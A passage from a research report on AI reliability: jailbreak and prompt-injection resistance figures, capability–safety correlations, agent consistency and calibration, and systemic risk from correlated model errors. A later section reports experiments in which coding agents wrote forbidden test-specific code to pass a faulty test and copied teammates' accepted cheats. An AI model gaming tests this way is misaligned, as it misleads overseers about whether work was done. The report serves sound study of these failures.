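Attacks on the leading models now take much more work, but they still succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours are an unstable measure of security because a new tool can reduce the work required without any change to the model.

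Developers increasingly measure resistance to prompt injection with a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, based on attacks that people wrote for public competitions. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario succeeds against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the 15-attempt figure is 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different attacks and safeguards, so these figures are better for tracking each company's progress than for comparing the two.

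The Decoder also reports that attackers had no success against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). They are not a random sample, because attackers switch to new methods when old ones stop working.

### What a passed test can establish

The main objection to robustness scores is that passing a fixed test puts no limit on how a model will behave on inputs outside it. A large sample usually allows predictions about future cases because they come from the same source, but an attacker can search for the one case the sample missed. A model might block 10,000 known attacks and still fail every time against a new one, and its developer may even have trained it on attacks very similar to those in the test.

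Adaptive testing is a partial answer, because the tester also looks for weaknesses in the particular model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks can bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. But when an adaptive test finds no weakness, it shows only that one team did not find one with the time and tools it had. Results are therefore most informative when they include the attacker's budget and access, and how quickly success rises with further effort. Howe and colleagues add that resistance to today's best attacks does not guarantee safety once attackers can run them for longer.

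A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee for every input within a defined range, including inputs that nobody has tested. One method for images, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. Suppose the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of σ, and the leading label would win with probability p. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no change to the image smaller than

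r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here r is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, treated as lists of pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, r is 0.64. In practice, the tester estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

The guarantee holds only within distance r, which is a serious limitation for language. A certificate might cover all texts that differ from the original by a few words, but an attacker can rewrite the whole message, and two requests with the same meaning may have no words in common. Zaremba and colleagues point out that smoothing, like adversarial training, requires the defender to specify the possible changes in advance. Nobody has a usable description of those changes for a chatbot or an agent that reads web pages.

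## Whether reliability improves along with capability

If calibration and robustness improve whenever general capability does, developers need not work on them separately. Individual experiments have given mixed results. For example, larger models make fewer confident errors, but they do not reliably resist attacks better unless developers train them to. Some researchers have looked for a general answer by checking how closely many different measures correlate with a single index of capability.

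### Building a capability index

Ren, Basart and colleagues developed this test in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title is their term for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. For example, a developer might train a larger model, see its score rise on a "safety" benchmark, and advertise a safer product.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the 12 scores to one. They first rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If z_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, its capability score is

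capability_i = Σ_j w_j × z_ij

PCA sets the weights w_j to make the capability score vary as much as possible between models, while keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. If all the benchmarks rise and fall together, the weights are nearly equal and the score works like an average.

The more strongly the benchmarks correlate, the more of the differences between models one number can capture. If every pair of b benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component captures this share of the variance:

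(1 + (b − 1) × r) / b

The average correlation between the 12 capability benchmarks was 0.675, which implies that a single score would explain about 70% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues found 70.8%, so one score describes these models fairly well but misses nearly a third of the variation.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety measure, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

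ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.4 low. A safety benchmark with a correlation of 0.675 correlates with capability as strongly as one capability benchmark typically correlates with another. A later proposal for classifying models under the EU AI Act also uses PCA.

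### How the choice of metric changes the verdict

The table shows the correlations for calibration and robustness in chat models. For the two calibration measures, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on the same questions instead of the capability score.

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Brier score on MMLU | 0.955 |
| RMS calibration error on MMLU | 0.201 |
| ANLI: reasoning questions chosen because older models failed them | 0.815 |
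| AdvGLUE: typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++: stronger word changes | 0.458 |
| GCG: automatically generated strings added to harmful requests | −0.284 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 |
| TAP: jailbreaks that another language model writes and refines | −0.428 |

Calibration seems almost entirely tied to capability when measured by the Brier score, and hardly at all when measured by RMS calibration error. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. If three models each reported a constant confidence ten points above their accuracy, they would have the same RMS calibration error, but their Brier scores could still differ because of differences in accuracy.

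| Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The three models are equally miscalibrated, but the Brier score ranks them by accuracy. Perfect calibration would improve the second model's score by only 0.01, while raising its accuracy to 90% would improve it by 0.12. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they recommend RMS error for that purpose as well as for comparing models.

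However, RMS error can depend on accuracy. Among models that assigned 100% confidence to every answer, for example, accuracy alone would determine it. The correlation of 0.201 is specific to these 26 models, and with so few, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.55.

Robustness results also depend on the scoring method. Accuracy on the unaltered questions behind AdvGLUE had a correlation of 0.617 with capability, almost the same as accuracy on the altered ones. Accuracy on altered questions mostly measures whether a model can answer such questions at all, unless testers divide it by accuracy on the original ones.

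More capable models tended to do worse on jailbreaks, although only the result for TAP is clearly distinguishable from chance. One possible reason is that a weak model can pass the test because it fails to follow a complicated jailbreak or to write anything harmful that works. Image classifiers showed a similar split. The correlation with capability was 0.979 for naturally difficult photographs and −0.418 for pixel changes computed to mislead the model.

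About half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely followed capability or training compute. Some properties clearly got worse, including sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer (−0.668).

Developers often give their newer models both more compute and more safety training, and either could produce a high correlation between a property and capability. Such a correlation therefore does not prove that the property improves without work aimed at it. A low correlation may mean that the property needs such work, or only that the measure is noisy. Ren and colleagues advise repeating the analysis as training methods change, since a new method can create or remove a link with capability.

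### Observational scaling laws

Principal component analysis (PCA) can also predict how future models will perform. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied PCA to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first component resembles an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

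Their law has two parts. Within a family of models, each component S rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute C:

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The components then predict accuracy A on a more complex task, with one set of coefficients for every family:

ln(A / (1 − A)) ≈ a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

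A model that used compute inefficiently should therefore perform like any other model with the same components. This lets researchers fit one curve to dozens of public models instead of training their own series, which usually gives only three to five points.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute alone. The formulas they published in May 2024 also worked for 20 models collected that September, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The law also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models, but this is much weaker evidence because each agent benchmark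 had only one or two models in the test set.

These predictions succeed for accuracy, but that does not show that calibration or consistency follows the same components. The line between capability and reliability measures is also partly a matter of choice. Ruan and colleagues include TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, among their capability benchmarks, while many developers present it as a measure of honesty. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.812 between TruthfulQA and capability.

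### Sudden jumps and the metric-artefact argument

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. If reliability behaved like this, we could infer little about the next generation of models from poor results today.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that the choice of metric can create the jump. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as right only if all five are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p⁵.

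| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

If a model must get all five digits of an answer right, and its errors on each digit are independent, raising its accuracy per digit from 50% to 70% leaves its score low, while raising it from 80% to 99% takes the score from 33% to 95%. A researcher who plots only complete answers will therefore see an ability appear suddenly, even though the model improved steadily. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues scored addition problems by how many digits were right, performance improved gradually with model size.

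This explains some jumps but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes multiple-choice tests in which performance began to improve only once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a third explanation for sudden jumps in ability. Training starts from random values, and for some skills a run either succeeds or fails almost completely. If 10% of runs learn a skill at one size and 90% at a larger size, a researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump, even if the share of successful runs rises gradually in between. Zhao and colleagues found such two-humped distributions even with continuous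 measures of loss. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

A jump that comes from the metric can still matter to users. Somebody who needs a correct total has no use for four correct digits out of five, so the steep curve describes a real change in how useful the model is. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what a score means for mastery of the task. However, the curve does not show that something abrupt happened inside the model. The same caution applies to reliability, because pass^k is also a product of probabilities and can stay low through several generations of steady progress before rising quickly.

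### Larger models that avoided fewer questions

An influential study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, concluded that scale had made models less reliable. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest from 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing information such as schedules. They estimated what percentage of people would fail each question and tried 15 natural wordings of each task.

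Replies were classed as correct, incorrect or avoidant, and the avoidant ones included refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question. Larger models and those with more post-training gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to wording. However, they also avoided far fewer questions and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead.

A model can become more accurate and still give more wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, an older model gets 20 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and avoids answering the other 60. Its successor gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and avoids 5. The successor is right more often when it answers (63% of the time instead of 50%), but it gives 15 more wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues found that people who checked models' answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions.

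The models also remained unreliable on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail when given "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when given "3913 + 92 =".

Avoidance fell partly because models learned to answer in the expected form, rather than because they became less cautious. Early base models often continued a question with irrelevant text, which Zhou and colleagues counted as avoidance. A model that stops doing this will score lower on avoidance even if its judgement about its own limits stays the same.

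Newer models now decline some questions, and the best get nearly all the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam right. But even GPT-6.2 Astra fails a few of those questions on every attempt, so there is still no class of easy questions on which users can assume a model makes no errors.

### Princeton's study of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested the relationship more directly, with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran the models as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web and reading files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent may change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

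| Dimension | Metrics | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy under each change divided by original accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
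| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | A language model reviews the record of each run |

The researchers designed the 12 metrics to be independent of accuracy. They combine them into an overall score:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency is the average of its outcome, action and resource scores, and robustness is the average of its three metrics. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. The overall score leaves out safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a high average.

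Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Claude models. On τ-bench, however, every agent was still overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed even modest progress. Discrimination stagnated or fell on GAIA. It rose on τ-bench, but from a very low level, and most agents' confidence was still no useful guide to which tasks they had failed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that success is easier to judge on τ-bench because the actions are limited and the simulated customer responds to them.

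Consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and they chose similar types of action across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely, particularly on GAIA.

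Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability produced only small gains in reliability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for example, are both more accurate than their predecessors, but neither is more reliable on GAIA.

### Testing the claim that reliability lags

Ren and colleagues' test, applied to the Princeton results, shows that accuracy and overall reliability are closely related. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy across the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages scores from the two benchmarks.

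| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.88 |
| Predictability (1 − Brier score) | 0.90 |
| Calibration (1 − ECE) | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.57 |
| Robustness, all three metrics | 0.50 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.42 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.15 |

With only 15 agents, chance could explain a correlation of 0.5 or less. The more accurate agents are clearly more reliable overall, so the claim that reliability lags is about how much reliability improves.

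The gains in accuracy and reliability are hard to compare because the two scales differ. Accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the agents, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability has less room to improve because its lowest score is already high, mostly because nearly every agent scores highly on robustness. The most accurate agent closes 76% of the gap between the lowest accuracy and 100%, while the most reliable agent closes 58% of the equivalent gap in reliability. Reliability still lags, but by much less than in the raw figures.

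The Brier score accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the least and most reliable agents. Since it depends heavily on accuracy, much of the measured gain in reliability is a gain in accuracy. The gains separate from accuracy are even smaller than the overall score implies. This supports the Princeton team's main conclusion but not their description of the metrics as independent of accuracy.

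Calibration error is also closely tied to accuracy here, unlike in *Safetywashing*, probably because the agents are overconfident. The least accurate agent completed 17% of its tasks and had an ECE of 0.64, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 81%. If an agent always reports 81% confidence, its calibration error will fall as its accuracy rises toward 81%, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail.

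Discrimination is a better test of whether agents recognise their failures, and the most accurate agent does badly on it, with an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. Its Brier score is 0.19, worse than the 0.16 it would have scored by reporting 80% confidence for every task. If AUROC replaced the Brier score in the overall formula, this agent's reliability would fall from 0.85 to 0.76, barely above the 0.74 of the least accurate agent. A reviewer on PREreview calls this sensitivity to weighting one of the study's main weaknesses.

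### The corrected consistency formula

Rabanser and colleagues also had to correct their measure of outcome consistency. The preprint compared the variance between runs with the largest variance possible at that success rate, but it used an estimator that is too large for this purpose. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, the observed variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the estimator gives 0.20. The consistency score was then 1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25, which the software raised to zero. Every task with mixed results got zero in this way, whether the agent succeeded in four runs or in two. The corrected formula for a task with success rate p is

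consistency = (2p − 1)²

This gives 1 for five successes in five runs, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. It also gives 1 for no successes, so an agent can score well by failing every time. The effect shows in the least accurate agent, whose outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of the ten in the middle, which range from 0.55 to 0.73. The four most accurate agents, which complete 75% to 80% of their tasks, range from 0.81 to 0.87.

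Users might find the agents less consistent than the corrected scores suggest. With five runs per task, a score of 0.85 means between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed results, depending on how the runs split. At 0.55, the lowest score, the share is between 47% and 70%. Consistency seems to improve at the top of the range, but even the best agents give mixed results on a substantial minority of tasks.

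### Limits of the test conditions

The test conditions may also have hidden some progress in consistency. The researchers set the temperature to zero to remove most random variation, except in the six reasoning models, which do not allow this and were run at the providers' default settings. All six date from December 2024 or later, so the comparison over time is between older models run without sampling and several newer ones probably run with it.

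By contrast, the high scores for tolerating tool faults may overstate agents' robustness. The test makes 20% of tool calls fail at first, but in the published pseudocode the test software then retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so the agent sees an error in about 2% of its calls. Most agents could therefore get a nearly perfect score without handling errors well.

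The final version of the study also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them and copies of the benchmark online. The small number of τ-bench tasks remains a problem, because with 26 tasks, the standard error for an agent that completes 80% of them is about eight percentage points.

The team ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Companies often improve reliability by adding retries, fallback procedures or human approval to the scaffold. The results may therefore understate how reliable a carefully built product using the same model can be, and the models might rank differently with other scaffolds.

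### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that until agents reach 100% accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to users. They accept that capability brings reliability at 100%, because an agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it always reports certainty. But they say that current agents are far from this on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

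Their own data support the reply. Two of the agents each complete about 50% of their tasks. One has an outcome consistency of 0.55 and keeps 96% of its accuracy when instructions are reworded, while the other has a consistency of 0.67 and keeps 87% of its accuracy. A company that runs the same standard request thousands of times might prefer the more consistent agent, and one whose customers phrase requests in many ways might prefer the agent that handles rewording better.

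The objection is stronger on tasks that models have nearly mastered. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than any model in the Princeton study, solved 92.4% of the task families in Humanity's First Exam on all 16 attempts. The most accurate models on the exam also did best on repeated attempts. These results are compatible with Princeton's because pass^k counts only tasks solved on every attempt, while Princeton's measure also gives credit for failing every time. Pass^k can therefore rise from higher accuracy alone. The exam also consists of short questions answered without tools, which give a model far fewer chances to go wrong than a long task does.

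A model can be highly accurate on the tasks it completes and still be unreliable. *Beyond accuracy* describes a test of 12 models for automating medical assessment, with three runs each. Most were highly accurate when they finished the task, but several that made no mistakes in one run failed completely in another. A hospital or medical school that tested each model only once could have ranked some of these among the best.

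## How the errors of single models could become a systemic risk

An unreliable model in one hospital is a local problem. In finance, systemic risk means the risk of damage that spreads through a whole system. A model's errors create this kind of risk only if many users suffer the same failure together or pass its effects on to one another. The table sets out four ways this could happen. Each is a chain of events that leads to large-scale harm only if every step occurs.

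| Pathway | Steps from a model's error to large-scale harm |
|---|---|
| Correlated failure | Many institutions use the same or similar models; the models make the same mistake; the institutions act on it at about the same time; the losses exceed what the rest of the system can absorb |
| Misplaced trust | A model gives a wrong answer confidently; the person or program checking it accepts it; the answer enters records and decisions; nobody notices until it has affected many people |
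| Spread between agents | One agent makes a mistake or breaks a rule; an automatic check accepts the result; other agents copy it; the behaviour reaches systems the first agent never touched |
| Severe rare errors | A few of a model's errors are very serious; heavy use makes some of them almost certain to occur; one occurs where a lot depends on the answer; the damage spreads beyond the user |

### Correlated failure

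Suppose that 1,000 institutions each face a 1% chance of making an error. The expected number of errors is 10, whether or not the institutions use the same model. Correlation affects how far the actual number can stray from 10. If n is the number of institutions, p is each one's chance of error and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation is

√( n p (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

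| Correlation | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance of no errors | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 65% | 2.6% |
| 1 (all share one fate) | 10 | 99 | 99% | 1% |

The last two figures in the middle row assume a beta-binomial distribution, a common model for events with a shared cause. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a cluster of 100 errors a realistic possibility. It also makes long runs without errors much more common, so such a run is weak evidence that a system is safe.

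*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a test where most questions have nine wrong options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. However, random choice is a low baseline, because two unrelated models might both pick a wrong option that was written to look plausible.

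More accurate models also agree more often by chance, simply because both are usually right. A standard correction is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to use the probability each model gives to every option, so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, but the cause is unknown.

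Shared errors limit what institutions can gain by consulting several models. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar result for programs written by 12 models. Voting brought less than half the improvement that independent errors would allow, and no group of models beat the best single one.

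The evidence is mixed on whether correlations between pairs of models predict how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models it tested failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about twice as many as a statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a standard correlation model closely matched how often 12 models failed together on medical questions. Mistakes in the answer key can also look like universal failures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong, and attributed some of the models' near-unanimous wrong answers to flaws in the test.

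*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If an event had a true probability of 70%, two perfect forecasters would both say 70% and have identical errors, although neither had made a mistake. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the unpredictability of the events rather than from mistakes the models share.

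The least certain step in this pathway is from shared benchmark errors to simultaneous decisions. None of these studies measures the ρ in the formula, because benchmarks give every model the same question, while two banks assess different borrowers, use different instructions and keep different records. Shared errors matter most when institutions face the same input, such as a news report, a new law or one person's job application.

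Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate hiring by 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If every firm ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the figure measures how much the models agree, not how often they wrongly exclude someone.

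### Misplaced trust

Shared mistakes do more harm when users don't catch them, and experiments suggest that people are poor at catching them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the advice almost never did. When accuracy earned no reward, they answered more questions than people without AI and got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. Rewarding accuracy made people rely on the advice less and override it more often.

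A person's initial confidence also affects how easily a model can mislead them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful model persuaded people 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer. Its success rate fell to a level not significantly above chance (21%) only when people had been very confident and received feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful. In trials without feedback, models changed the minds of unsure people 89% of the time and of confident people 44% of the time. The people most likely to consult a model about an unfamiliar subject are therefore the easiest to mislead.

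Asking people to review every answer does not solve the problem if they cannot tell which answers are wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. The advice they rejected was correct about two-thirds of the time (20.8% of all trials) and wrong the rest (9.7%). Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that relying on AI too little can be as harmful as relying on it too much.

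Laboratory studies may also understate reliance on AI, because they often give advice to people who did not ask for it. In an event-planning task in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who could choose whether to request advice copied it word for word twice as often as those who received it automatically.

Using a second model as the checker brings back the problem of correlated errors. Kim and colleagues found that model judges tend to overrate less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice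 versions of the questions, with 41% against the Llama model's 51%.

Misplaced trust can cause harm on a large scale only if an error stays hidden while it affects many people. The experiments do not test this. Most of them deliberately gave people bad advice in short tasks with little at stake, whereas trusting a model that is usually right can be sensible. The first users harmed by an error may warn others. They can do so quickly when a program crashes, but it could take years when a model misjudges long-term loans.

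### Spread between agents

When agents build on each other's results, one error can lead to many. If ten agents work in sequence, and each has an independent 1% chance of adding a mistake that no later agent corrects, the final result has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one. Agents can also imitate each other's behaviour, which could spread a failure much faster.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions required agents to report any task they could not complete and forbade code written specially for the tests. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test. In team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submitted code. The table gives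 results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates or examples | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But testing agents individually would clearly not have predicted well how they behaved in a team. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record for other agents to read. Even rejected cheats had an effect, probably because they showed other agents a method that worked.

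Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

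The behaviour also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Models may rank differently elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference was much smaller when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%). A cheat might therefore need a lasting shared record, such as a code repository, to spread beyond the agents that saw it. The experiments used tasks that no agent could complete honestly, and researchers planted the first cheat in most of them. They are strong evidence that agents copy each other under these conditions, but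 they do not show how often an accepted cheat would arise and do damage in ordinary work.

### Severe rare errors

A large-scale failure could also start with one exceptionally bad answer. If a model makes a very serious error once in 100,000 answers, a test of 10,000 questions has about a 90% chance of missing it. A service that gives 10 million answers a day would make about 100 such errors daily.

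Accuracy counts a slightly wrong date and an invented court ruling as one error each. To separate them, Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored the answers of 21 open-weight models to 10,000 questions on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). Wang then borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. If N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m,

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

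A smaller b means that the number of errors falls more slowly as severity rises. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. If the formula held across the scale, about 49 of every 1,000 DeepSeek errors with a severity of at least 1 would have a severity of at least 3, compared with about 6 of every 1,000 for Ministral.

Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b. Three human experts who scored 519 answers agreed well with one another and classed 39% of the severe errors as fabrications. Most of the mildest errors were facts the model recalled wrongly.

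The slopes are sensitive to where on the severity scale each line starts, and Wang's method chooses that point separately for each model. When language models did the scoring, the line for DeepSeek-V3.2 started at a severity of 0.5 and the line for Ministral at 2.5, so they described different parts of the scale. The relationship between slope and model size also changes direction with the starting point, so it is unclear whether larger models make a greater share of severe errors. Counting errors with a severity of 3 or more gives better evidence for the main finding than the slopes do, because it applies the same threshold to every model, and 58 pairs of models with similar accuracy still differed significantly.

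Minor errors did not reliably predict severe ones. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones, but the prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models. Testers therefore have to look for severe errors directly. The study excluded proprietary and reasoning models, and some of its questions were designed to provoke fabrication, so its error rates do not apply to everyday use of the leading models.

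The severity scale measures how false and misleading an answer is, not how much damage it does. An invented court ruling may ruin one case without affecting any other. An error can become systemic only if it occurs in something many people depend on, such as a payment system or widely used software, and gets past any checks there.

### Finance as an example

Finance offers the most developed example, because regulators already look for institutions that could fail together. Suppose that many funds use AI agents that read the same news. A false report leads the agents to sell, and prices fall. Funds that invested borrowed money then have to sell more, and the banks that lent to them make losses and cut lending to other customers. Diversifying within a single fund may not help. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) warns that if agents applying 21 investment methods all use the same language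 model, their shared errors can turn those methods into "a single hidden bet".

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated the first part of this chain. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and separated each model's trades into a response to the gap between price and true value, and a remainder. If σ² is the variance of one model's remainder and ρ is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average over N models is

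(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

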